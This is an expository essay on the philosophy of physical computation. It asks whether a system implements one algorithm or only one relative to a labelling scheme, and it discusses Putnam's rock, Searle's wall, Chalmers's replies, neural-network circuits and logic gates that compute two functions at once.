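# Does an AI system implement one algorithm, or only one relative to a level of description?

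## What it means to say that a system runs an algorithm

An engineer can explain a robot's path through an obstacle course by naming the algorithm it runs, the step-by-step procedure that fixes each of its moves. Suppose the robot came to a crate, turned left, and kept the crate on its right until the way to the goal was clear. The engineer explains that it did this because it runs a wall-following algorithm. A robot with a different pathfinding algorithm, such as one that first works out the shortest route on a map, might have turned right at the same crate. In *Computation in Context*, the philosopher Curtis-Trudel (2024) uses a similar robot to argue that naming an algorithm explains the path only if the robot does not also run another algorithm that leads elsewhere.

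Computer scientists often explain machines this way, and cognitive scientists and AI researchers do the same for brains and neural networks. But an algorithm is a mathematical object, while a robot consists of metal, voltages and turning wheels. *Computation in Physical Systems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the name "the problem of computational implementation" for the question of what must be true of a physical system for it to run an algorithm. A system implements, or runs, an algorithm when the system's states and transitions match those of the algorithm, and most of the difficulty is in saying what counts as a match.

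### The simple mapping account

A state is the condition a thing is in at one moment, and a transition is the change from one state to the next. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes a step-by-step algorithm by its set of states, the subset of those that are initial states, and a function that maps each state to the next. The wall-following algorithm's states include "obstacle ahead" and "turning left", and its transition function maps the first to the second.

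One of the earliest accounts of implementation goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s. Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. To apply it, one groups the system's physical states into types, maps the types to the states of the algorithm, and checks whether the physical transitions match the algorithm's. In symbols, let p stand for a physical state, s for a state of the algorithm, and f for the map from physical states to the algorithm's states. The system implements the algorithm if, for every transition s₁ → s₂ of the algorithm, the following holds:

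> Whenever the system is in a physical state p₁ with f(p₁) = s₁, it goes next into a physical state p₂ with f(p₂) = s₂.

The map f groups physical states because the robot has far more of them than any algorithm has states. A voltage can take any value within a range, so an ordinary physical description gives the robot uncountably many states. Countless slightly different sensor voltages, battery charges and motor temperatures are compatible with a crate standing in front of the robot, and f maps all of them to "obstacle ahead". It maps every physical state in which the right wheel turns faster than the left to "turning left". If the robot always passes from a physical state of the first type into one of the second, the transition from "obstacle ahead" to "turning left" matches. If the robot sometimes rams the crate, the transition does not match, and the robot does not run the algorithm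 under this map.

Taken literally, the condition covers only the states that the robot actually passes through, and many philosophers require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes counterfactual accounts, which also require that the robot would have turned if a crate had been there. Causal accounts require p₁ to cause the transition to p₂. Both kinds of account keep the map f but require a stronger link between one physical state and the next.

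### Labelling schemes and levels

The map f combines two decisions, which Curtis-Trudel represents as separate functions. A grouping function g takes each fine-grained physical state to a type. An assignment function a then takes each type to a state or value of the algorithm, so that f(p) = a(g(p)). Curtis-Trudel calls the combination a labelling scheme, a term from Copeland's *What is computation?* (1996).

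Engineers design modern digital circuits, such as a single memory cell in the robot's computer, to settle at one of two voltages, one near 0 volts and the other around 2 or 3 volts. The usual grouping puts voltages within a small margin of 0 into the type "low" and those within a small margin of the upper value into the type "high", and leaves out the rest. The usual assignment gives "low" the value 0 and "high" the value 1. Nothing in the physics of a single cell requires this assignment, and some early electronic computers reversed it.

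On Curtis-Trudel's definition, a system implements an algorithm relative to a labelling scheme if the system's transitions match the algorithm's under that scheme. "The robot runs a wall-following algorithm" is then short for a claim that also names a scheme, much as "the train leaves at nine" is short for a claim that also names a time zone.

A level of description specifies less than a labelling scheme does. It fixes only how coarsely one distinguishes the system's states and parts, for example as single electrons, voltages or whole blocks of memory. Two engineers can describe a memory cell at the same level, each sorting its voltages into two types, but draw the boundary between the types in different places. They can also agree on the boundary but swap the 0 and the 1. In both cases, their labelling schemes differ although their level of description is the same. The common remark that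 a system runs an algorithm "relative to a level of description" is therefore incomplete, because the level alone does not determine which algorithm the system counts as running.

Another well-known use of "level" comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three ways of analysing a system that processes information. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces his questions for each. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why it solves that one. The level of representation and algorithm concerns the form of the inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementational level concerns how the system is physically realised. Marr's own example was an adding machine, which Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) discuss in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*. The computational level covers the fact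 that the machine adds numbers, the algorithmic level covers whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals, and the implementational level covers whether it is made of gears or transistors. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that these are levels of analysis, unlike levels of organisation, which place a whole above its parts. In Marr's terms, the problem of implementation is how far the physical facts determine the algorithmic ones.

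### What an algorithm explains beyond input and output

The algorithmic level matters because two systems can turn the same input into the same output by different steps. Selection sort finds the smallest entry in a list, swaps it into first place, and repeats this on the remainder. Mergesort, as Sedgewick and Wayne describe it in *Mergesort*, divides the list into halves, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two. Given the list 3 1 4 2, selection sort turns it into 1 3 4 2, then 1 2 4 3, then 1 2 3 4. Mergesort sorts the half 3 1, which gives 1 3 4 2, then the half 4 2, which gives 1 3 2 4, and merges the halves into 1 2 3 4. The input, the output and even the first intermediate list are the same, but the second intermediate list is 1 2 4 3 under selection sort and 1 3 2 4 under mergesort.

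The two algorithms also differ in how many comparisons they make. To sort n entries, selection sort makes n − 1 comparisons to find the smallest, n − 2 to find the next, and so on down to 1, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. Mergesort can halve a list of n entries only about log₂ n times before it reaches single entries, and each round of merging takes at most n comparisons, so the total is at most n log₂ n, the bound given in Taylor University's *Merge Sorts*. For a thousand entries, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and mergesort fewer than 10,000. University of Washington's *Comparison Sorting* (2016) classes selection sort's growth rate as O(n²) and mergesort's as O(n log n). The gap widens quickly as the list grows. Taylor University's page estimates that a home computer takes 2.8 hours to sort a million entries with insertion sort, another O(n²) algorithm, and one second with mergesort.

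Suppose a laptop that sorts lists takes about four times as long whenever the list doubles in length. Saying that it runs selection sort explains this, while saying only that it sorts lists does not. The explanation also supports the claim that if the laptop had run mergesort instead, doubling the list would have little more than doubled the time. An algorithm is more specific than the function from inputs to outputs, and less specific than a program. Different programs can express mergesort, and mergesort computes the same function as quicksort, another sorting algorithm. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) places algorithms in the middle of three levels for this reason.

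### Neural networks

A programmer can usually tell us which algorithm a laptop is running. A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, has no such programmer. It consists of simple units arranged in layers, and numbers pass from the input layer through the middle, or hidden, layers to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed factors, called weights, and adds up the results. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. A unit's final number for a given input is its activation. During training, a procedure adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down an algorithm for the finished network to follow, so if it runs one, researchers have to find it.

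Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. They chose its weights themselves. Its task is to take two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs stand in the same relation: two matching pairs count as a yes, and so do two mismatched ones. The first two units of its first hidden layer have the activations

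h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs of the first pair. Inputs 1 and 0 give the activations 1 and 0. Inputs 0 and 1 give 0 and 1. Equal inputs give 0 and 0. The two activations are therefore equal exactly when the inputs are equal, and one can read the pair as a single value of an algorithm, "same" or "different".

This reading is also a labelling scheme. The grouping sorts pairs of activations into equal and unequal, and the assignment gives these types the values "same" and "different". Neither unit is enough alone, since h₁ is 0 both when the inputs are equal and when they are 0 and 1. In trained networks the grouping is harder to find, because training tends to spread a piece of information over many units, each of which also helps carry other information.

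In neural network research, a circuit is a subset of the units and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. For example, h₁ and h₂ with their connections would be a candidate circuit for comparing the first pair. Researchers test such a claim with an intervention, in which they set part of the system to a chosen value and observe what follows. When the small network receives the inputs 1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If a researcher then sets h₁ to 1, the later layers receive the same numbers as they would from the inputs 1 and 0, and the network behaves as if the first pair differed.

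As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can record and change every activation in an artificial network, limited only by the amount of computation required. Nobody can do this to a brain at will. Networks are therefore unusually useful for finding out how much about a system's algorithm is still open once every physical or numerical fact is available.

### Three questions in one phrase

The claim that a system runs an algorithm only "relative to a description" can be about whether any algorithm fits the system, whether only one fits, or what justifies choosing one. People confuse these questions, but answering one does not necessarily settle the others.

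Once someone has fixed a labelling scheme, whether an algorithm fits is a matter of fact. If we read the laptop's memory cells as the entries of a list, the cells either go through the states of selection sort or they do not. The philosopher Schweizer, who defends the simple mapping account, concludes from it that implementing an algorithm is not an intrinsic property of a physical system and depends purely on what an observer ascribes to it. This is plausible for the choice of scheme, but much less plausible for whether the algorithm fits under that scheme, since an observer who has settled on a scheme can still be wrong about the laptop.

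It is harder to say whether only one algorithm fits, partly because it is unclear how to count algorithms. Some algorithms that seem to be alternatives differ only in how much detail they specify. Stochastic gradient descent is a general method for training networks, and Adam is a more specific version of it, so a computer that runs Adam runs both. Blass and colleagues argue that no single notion of "the same algorithm" serves every purpose. In one of their examples, Blass alphabetises exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion sort, and merging the stacks in pairs. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. The stack size can be changed gradually from one case to the other, and no single change seems to turn the algorithm into a different one.

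Other rival descriptions are incompatible, such as selection sort and mergesort. An observer who sees only the laptop's inputs and outputs cannot tell which of the two it is running. If the observer also looks into the memory while the laptop sorts 3 1 4 2, and finds 1 2 4 3, they can rule out mergesort, at least if the cells stand for the list entries in the obvious order. But someone could still defend mergesort by proposing a labelling on which the same cells stand for 1 3 2 4.

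We need a reason to reject that scheme. Candidates include the purpose for which engineers built the machine, the simplicity of the scheme, and whether the scheme, fixed in advance, correctly predicts behaviour such as the robot's path through a new course. Putnam and the philosopher John Searle argued that, with no limit on labelling, every sufficiently complex system implements every algorithm. The robot would then run both the wall-following algorithm and the shortest-route algorithm, and naming either would no longer explain why it turned left at the crate.

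## The argument that every system implements every algorithm

Putnam set out the argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He aimed it at functionalism, a theory of mind that he had founded. In its computational form, the theory holds that anything that runs the right program has a mind. If a rock runs every program, the theory implies that a rock has a mind, and most people would rather give up the theory than accept that. But the argument doesn't depend on any assumption about minds, so it applies equally to the robot and the laptop.

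### Putnam's rock

Putnam began with a very simple kind of algorithm, the finite-state automaton without input. It has a finite number of states and a rule that fixes which state follows each one. His example has two states, A and B, and each always leads to the other, so an automaton that starts in A runs through the sequence ABABABA.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction in detail. Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total state twice, where a total state includes every physical detail. His reason was that radiation from some natural clock reaches every ordinary object and leaves it slightly different at each moment. Let s₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Now label the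 odd sets A and the even sets B:

> f(s₁) = f(s₃) = f(s₅) = f(s₇) = A
>
> f(s₂) = f(s₄) = f(s₆) = B

Minute by minute, the rock goes through ABABABA. Each A-minute leads to a B-minute and each B-minute to an A-minute, which is all that the simple mapping account requires. The argument needs the assumption that no total state recurs, because if the rock had returned at 12:01 to its exact state at 12:00, that state would have needed both labels.

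The same method works for other algorithms. If we label the first four sets 3 1 4 2, 1 3 4 2, 1 2 4 3 and 1 2 3 4, the rock has sorted a list by selection sort in four minutes. If we change the third label to 1 3 2 4, the rock has sorted the list by mergesort, although its physical states are the same.

According to Chalmers, Putnam uses the time only to pick out the states, so the objection that these labels change with time misreads him. A total state that belongs to s₁ would count as A whenever it occurred. Another objection is that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural state because the things it lists have nothing in common, but Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it. The robot's state "obstacle ahead" also covers many different physical conditions, although those at least have the crate in common.

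### Searle's wall and Copeland's theorem

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs. Schweizer notes that Searle gave no proof.

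*Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz, 1998) describes Copeland's method for labelling the parts of a wall so that a formal specification of a computer's architecture and an algorithm for it is true of the wall. According to what Copeland calls Searle's theorem, such a labelling scheme exists for any object with enough distinguishable parts. To find the scheme for the wall, one runs Wordstar on a real computer and records the contents of each register, a small internal memory unit, at every step. One then chooses a part of the wall to stand for each register. The state of that part during the first interval is labelled with the register's contents at the first step, and so on for each later step.

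Behind such proofs is an elementary fact about structure. Suppose an algorithm has n states, m₁ to mₙ, and a relation R that holds between each state and its successor. Take any n types of physical state, p₁ to pₙ, and pair each pᵢ with mᵢ. Then define a relation R′ on the physical types:

> pᵢ R′ pⱼ exactly when mᵢ R mⱼ.

The pairing now preserves the structure perfectly, because we copied R′ from R. The physical system only needs to have n types of state, and we can always find these in a system with infinitely many fine-grained states. According to Schweizer, Copeland remarked that Searle's theorem is essentially the objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Newman pointed out that if we know only that things in the world stand in relations with a given structure, we know little more than how many things there are. Researchers have since proved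 a related theorem for neural networks.

But R′ is only a relation we have defined, and the pairing does not guarantee that a system in pᵢ will go into pⱼ. Putnam and Copeland solve this problem by taking the physical states in the order they occur, so that the passage of time provides the transitions. This works only for one stretch of one object's history, and the first replies to the argument rely on that limit.

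### What would follow

If the argument is sound, we say almost nothing about a robot when we say that it runs a wall-following algorithm. We could establish the claim just by checking that the robot has enough states, without opening it up or watching it move, and a pail of water would pass the same check. Computer scientists and cognitive scientists, who ascribe algorithms to machines and brains but hardly ever to pails, would be wrong about nearly everything they exclude.

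Prediction would also fail. Knowing that the robot runs a wall-following algorithm should let us predict that it will turn left at the next crate. But the robot would also run algorithms that send it right, and we would have no reason to prefer either prediction. Retrodiction, the derivation of behaviour that has already been observed, would succeed trivially, because whichever way the robot went, it would run some algorithm that leads that way. Similarly, the state the rock enters at 12:08 has no label yet, so we can call it A or B as we please.

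Many explanations would fail, because they depend on contrasts. We explained the laptop's slowness on long lists by saying that it runs selection sort and not mergesort. If it runs every sorting algorithm at once, it runs both, and the difference between them can't explain why it is slow. We would also lose contrasts between systems. Vision scientists say that people with certain brain injuries grasp objects less accurately partly because their brains don't compute depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Under Putnam's recipe, injured brains and rocks also perform this computation, so the explanation fails.

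### Transitions that did not happen

The obvious reply is that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a rock warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label these temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to work as a device that keeps flipping a bit. But the sun caused the step from 0 to 1, and if someone had brought the rock to temperature T in the evening, it might have cooled instead.

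Chalmers finds two faults in Putnam's construction. First, the transitions that occurred are unreliable, since a gust of wind at 12:03 could have sent the rock into a state with no label. Putnam tried to show that each state determines the next, but he did so by assuming that the rock's surroundings during the next minute were already known. In Chalmers's view, this is close to assuming the next state itself. Second, the construction leaves out transitions that did not occur. If the automaton also has a state C that leads to D, the rock must be such that it would have gone to D if it had been in C. Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states in one run, and many different automata share any given trace.

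So Chalmers requires that for every transition of the automaton, whether or not it occurs, a system in a state of the first type would reliably go into a state of the second. Putnam's objection to this kind of requirement was that claims about what would have happened rest on a vague notion of how similar one possible world is to another. This objection seems weak against Chalmers's version, which, like a physical law, requires the transition to follow in all or most situations, however similar they are to the actual one.

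Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, such as one requiring causal relations among the program's states, could probably block the conclusion that every object runs every program. He thought a deeper problem would remain, because nothing is a 0 or a 1 until someone interprets it that way. But that objection is about how physical states are labeled, while the stricter definition constrains the transitions between them.

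### A clock and a dial

The stricter requirement is easy to satisfy. Chalmers shows that any system with a clock and a dial meets it for every automaton without input. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states without repeating one. A dial is any part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one it is set to, and it could be as simple as a mark on a rock.

Take an automaton in which A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C, so Putnam's recipe gives C no physical counterpart. With a dial we can supply one, by labelling each combination of clock state and dial setting:

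| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

Suppose the dial is in fact at 1. The system then runs through ABAB reliably, because the clock advances whatever the conditions around it. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the system would have been in C and would have gone on to A, as the automaton requires. An automaton with more unvisited states needs more dial settings. The clock must also never run out, or the last column would have no successor, but Chalmers thinks that most continuous systems contain such a clock.

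He attributes this result to the type of automaton used. Without input, each state has exactly one successor, so an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states until it enters a loop. A clock already has nearly all of that structure. The robot's algorithm is different because what the robot does after "moving forward" depends on whether its sensors detect a crate.

Adding inputs only partly blocks the argument. Suppose a system records every input it receives, so that each possible sequence of inputs puts it into a different state. We can then label each state with the state the automaton would be in after the same sequence. Chalmers proves that a system with such a record and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. One of his examples is a machine that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. If such a system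 always outputs zero, it counts as running the primality test.

This result is serious for anyone who explains systems by their algorithms. Suppose a programmer slows mergesort down so that it outputs its sorted list at the same time as selection sort. A laptop that logs its inputs and runs either algorithm would then count as running both, even though it meets every condition on what it would have done with inputs it never received. Testing the laptop on more lists would not help show which algorithm it runs.

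### States with separate parts

Chalmers attributes the problem to these automata representing a state as a single item with no parts. He therefore introduces the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the input and the current values of the components. To implement such an automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the right transitions.

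In the previous section's sorting example, someone defended mergesort by proposing that the laptop's cells stand for 1 3 2 4 when they seem to hold 1 2 4 3. This is possible if one label covers the whole memory, but not if each of the four cells has its own label. In the last two steps of selection sort, the list goes from 1 2 4 3 to 1 2 3 4, so the second cell holds 2 both times. In the corresponding steps of mergesort, the list goes from 1 3 2 4 to 1 2 3 4, so the second entry changes from 3 to 2. The second cell can't stand for that entry, because the cell stays the same while the entry changes.

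A defender could enlarge the region for the second entry to include a step counter, so that the region differs between the two steps. But the labels would also have to give the right result for combinations that never came up, such as the same counter reading with other numbers in the other cells. Twenty components with two values each have more than a million joint states, and each must lead to the right successor. A clock and a dial cannot meet this requirement, since every component's label would depend on the same two parts.

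Some false implementations still satisfy the definition. Chalmers describes a system in which each region copies the contents of all the regions, plus the input, at every step. Each region then contains enough information for us to give it whatever label the algorithm requires. With three regions, the contents triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could keep doing this, though he would still like a definition that excludes such systems.

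Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, is more concerned about this, because a weighing scale can produce the same effect in a single step. The scale holds up to eight weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are present. The weights stand for the digits of a binary number, and each pointer position is labelled "prime" or "not prime" according to the number it corresponds to. The scale passes as a primality tester because the weights are in separate places and the pointer responds correctly to every combination. One can even choose the code for each digit separately, so that an empty scale "computes" that seventeen is prime.

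The person who labels the pointer does all the testing for primes. Mallah proposes limiting what a physical state may reveal. If a part of the system stands for the value "prime", we should not also be able to tell from its physical state which number went in. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar condition due to Anderson and Piccinini, which requires a physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the state it stands for. The rock in the sun fails this test because its temperature reveals whether the current 0 is the first or the second, and the label 0 does not.

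Chalmers's requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. Many computers move data around while a program runs, so a given item has no fixed place in the hardware. He acknowledges the problem and suggests two possible repairs. One is to describe the computer first as running a more complicated automaton that keeps track of where everything is.

### Honest models

Copeland restricted the labelling scheme more directly. On Scheutz's account, he made three complaints about the wall: the real computer that supplied the recording did the computing, the labels work only for the interval that the recording covers, and they do not support claims about what the wall would have done in other circumstances. He therefore counted a pairing of an object with a scheme as an "honest" model only if the scheme was not constructed after the fact and gives the right results for what the object would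 have done. In his view, an object computes a function only if it has an honest model of some architecture and algorithm for that function.

Scheutz argues that walls pass even this test. He assigns the labels one interval at a time by following the automaton's own transition table, so nobody has to record a real computer first. It is doubtful that this satisfies the condition about hindsight. The procedure is available in advance, but nobody can tell which physical states will receive which label without knowing which states the wall will pass through.

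In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang raise a more telling objection. Copeland had challenged anyone who believes that the solar system computes its own motion to name its architecture. He thought it ludicrous that the planets could form a set of registers whose bits shift to the right. Campbell and Yang propose a simpler architecture, the cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change together according to fixed rules. In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Campbell and Yang let it depend on the whole row, and add one permanently marked cell so that the others can be told apart.

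They then encode the solar system in the row. To give the Earth's position along one axis, they divide the axis into halves, quarters and eighths, and use one cell for each division. With two axes and three cells for each, the Earth's position might be 110000 now and 011000 a moment later. Rules that turn the first row into the second are easy to write. With more cells for velocities, masses and the other bodies, and rules that follow the laws of motion, the row continues to match the solar system as it changes. The scheme also appears legitimate, because astronomers can write the rules in advance, as they do when they predict eclipses, and the rules would still work if the planets were moved to new starting positions.

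The match is less exact than this suggests, because however many cells one uses, two slightly different states of the solar system can give the same row now and different rows later. The rules can then correctly predict only one of them. Engineers prevent this in digital circuits by making voltages settle near one of two values, but planets do not settle near the nearest eighth of an axis. Copeland's two conditions do not cover this difference, so he would need a third to exclude the solar system on these grounds.

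Campbell and Yang accept that their conclusion extends to every deterministic system. The claim that everything computes something is much weaker than the claim that everything computes everything. Even if the solar system computes the laws of motion, it does not run Wordstar, and a robot that runs one pathfinding algorithm need not run other pathfinding algorithms. The contrasts that explanations require therefore remain. We do lose the everyday distinction between computers and everything else, but Campbell and Yang think a theory of the mind can do without it.

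### Which restriction

Putnam's rock and Searle's wall show that we must restrict the labelling in some way. Even someone who treats implementation as a relation between a system, an algorithm and a labelling scheme needs a reason to use one scheme and ignore the rest.

The argument that every system implements every algorithm is of little help in choosing the restriction, because most candidates exclude the wall and then disagree about other cases. Under Campbell and Yang's preferred account, which requires only that the right counterfactuals hold, the solar system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes accounts on which the states must represent something, or the parts must have the function of computing, and these would most likely exclude the solar system. The accounts divide differently over a person who works through an algorithm with pencil and paper. Schweizer holds that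 the marks on the page implement the algorithm although no mark causes the next, and concludes that a causal restriction is too strict. Chalmers, who favours such a restriction, replies to a similar case that the marks do depend on one another, through the person who reads and writes them.

People's intuitions about planets and pencil marks differ about as much as the theories do, so it is more useful to look at a device whose physics everyone agrees on. We can then ask whether two different algorithms can both fit it once we exclude the tricks with clocks, recordings and pointers.

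## Devices that compute two functions at once

Digital computers are built from logic gates, small circuits whose inputs and outputs stand for 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A single gate can compute both functions, even though they are among the simplest computations and the physics of the circuit is undisputed.

### Swapping 0 and 1

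Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high if both inputs are high, and otherwise low. The last two columns of this table translate that behaviour into 0s and 1s in two ways:

| Inputs | Output | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
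|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, and the fourth is the truth table for OR. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

Two functions are duals if swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns each into the other. The swap leaves a few functions unchanged because they are their own duals, such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Fresco and colleagues calculate how rare such functions are. A function of n inputs has 2ⁿ rows in its truth table, and the rows form opposite pairs, such as 01 and 10. If a function is its own dual, opposite rows must have opposite outputs, so half of the outputs determine the other half. Of the 16 possible functions with two inputs,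 4 are their own duals, but the proportion falls to one in 65,536 with five inputs. Making a circuit larger therefore doesn't in itself remove the ambiguity, although this count treats all functions as equally likely, and engineers and evolution do not pick functions at random.

The same thing happens with quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a device's output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. The device adds if x volts stand for the number x, and multiplies if x volts stand for 2ˣ, because 2ˣ × 2ʸ = 2ˣ⁺ʸ. When it receives 2 volts and 3 volts and outputs 5 volts, it has computed either 2 + 3 = 5 or 4 × 8 = 32. Engineers long made use of this with the slide rule. As Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, its user adds two lengths but reads off a product, because the marks follow a logarithmic scale.

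The two readings of the gate are consistent, even though AND turns 1, 0 into 0 and OR turns 1, 0 into 1. "1, 0" means high and low under the first reading and low and high under the second, and the output voltage is low in both cases. Translating either column back into voltages gives the same physical table. Suppose the gate's inputs come from two sensors on the robot, one facing forward and one facing right, and a high output makes it turn. We can say that the robot turns if there is a crate ahead and a crate on its right. We can also describe the same rule with "or" by saying that the robot does not turn if there is no crate ahead or no crate on its right.

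### Three voltage bands

It is harder to dismiss a gate that Shagrir (2022) describes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. It works with three bands of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Its output is high only if both inputs are high, low only if both are low, and otherwise middle. To read it as an ordinary gate with two values, we have to put the middle band together with one of the others:

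| Inputs | Output | Low and middle are 0, high is 1 | Low is 0, middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
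| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If we drop the repeated rows, the third column is again AND and the fourth is OR. High is 1 and low is 0 in both columns this time, but the boundary between high and low is in a different place. In a labelling scheme, the ambiguity of the two-voltage gate lies in the assignment, since both readings sort the voltages into the same types but give those types opposite values. The three-band gate is ambiguous in the grouping, because the two readings sort its voltages into types differently.

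The two readings of the three-band gate also carry different information. If one input is high and the other is low, we can infer from the AND reading that the output is not high, and from the OR reading that it is not low. Neither fact implies the other, and we need both to work out that the output is in the middle band.

Another of Shagrir's gates shows that the second ambiguity is distinct from the first, which the example of AND and OR leaves in doubt because the two are duals. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and otherwise middle. If we group middle with high, the gate computes OR. If we group middle with low, it computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. Swapping 0 and 1 never turns XOR into OR, so the difference must come from the grouping.

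Side by side, with the same two inputs, these gates can form a machine that adds two binary digits. When both inputs are high, the AND/OR gate outputs a high voltage and the XOR/OR gate a middle one. If we group middle with low, the output is 10, which is binary for two, the correct sum of 1 and 1. If we group middle with high, the output is 11, and the machine is a pair of OR gates. Shagrir argues that one could build circuits of any size this way, each implementing two different automata with the same number of gates.

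The case for saying that the three-band gate computes two functions doesn't rely on the tricks used to argue that a rock runs every program. Both readings use the same voltages on the same wires at the same time, and they hold for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. The gate therefore meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing both AND and OR, though it does not run every program. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming.

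Specifying a level of description is sometimes enough to distinguish two computations. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device that computes AND if we sort its voltages into two types, and multiplies if we sort them more finely. But specifying a level can't distinguish the two readings of the three-band gate, because we sort its voltages into two types in both.

### What the voltages represent

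Shagrir starts from the fact that one device can implement several automata. When we classify devices by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one setting and a different one in another. Something other than the device's physics must settle which automaton counts, because the physics is the same for all of them. He thinks the choice depends on content, which is what the device's states represent. Sprevak and others have given versions of the same argument.

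For example, suppose you and I both add numbers, you with an ordinary adding circuit and I with the machine made of three-band gates. We would say that our machines perform the same computation, even though mine also implements a pair of OR gates. We would stop saying this if I later used mine for a task that relied on the OR gates. Shagrir also imagines a sensor whose low and middle outputs both represent apples and whose high output represents oranges. Here we should group low with middle. If we moved the sensor to a place where the middle output represented oranges, we should group middle with high instead, although nothing inside the sensor had changed.

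He thinks a change of content matters only if it changes which states have the same content. If low and middle had stood for green and high for red, the grouping would have been the same as with apples and oranges. Knowing which states share a content settles the grouping for the three-band gate, but it helps less with the two-voltage gate, where low and high stand for different things whichever of them we call 1. To get AND rather than OR there, one has to say more about what the voltages stand for, such as the numbers zero and one.

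Opponents raise several objections to appealing to content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematical theory of computation does not seem to presuppose representation. Fresco and colleagues add that it is notoriously hard to say what makes a state represent something. If computation depends on representation, explaining mental representation in terms of computation also risks being circular. Shagrir replies that such a theory is possible as long as it also explains representation in terms that are neither mental nor semantic.

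In the sensor example, though, content may be unnecessary. Suppose a sorting machine drops a fruit into the left box when the sensor's output is low or middle, and into the right box when it is high. We can group the outputs by what the machine does with them, without mentioning apples or oranges.

### The gate's function in a larger mechanism

Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device determines what it computes, but denies that this has to be content. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to compute and whose parts also have functions, much as the parts of the digestive system do. One advantage of this account is that it makes sense of mistakes. It treats a broken adding machine as failing to do what it is for, whereas accounts that look only at the transitions a device goes through imply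 that the machine correctly computes some other function.

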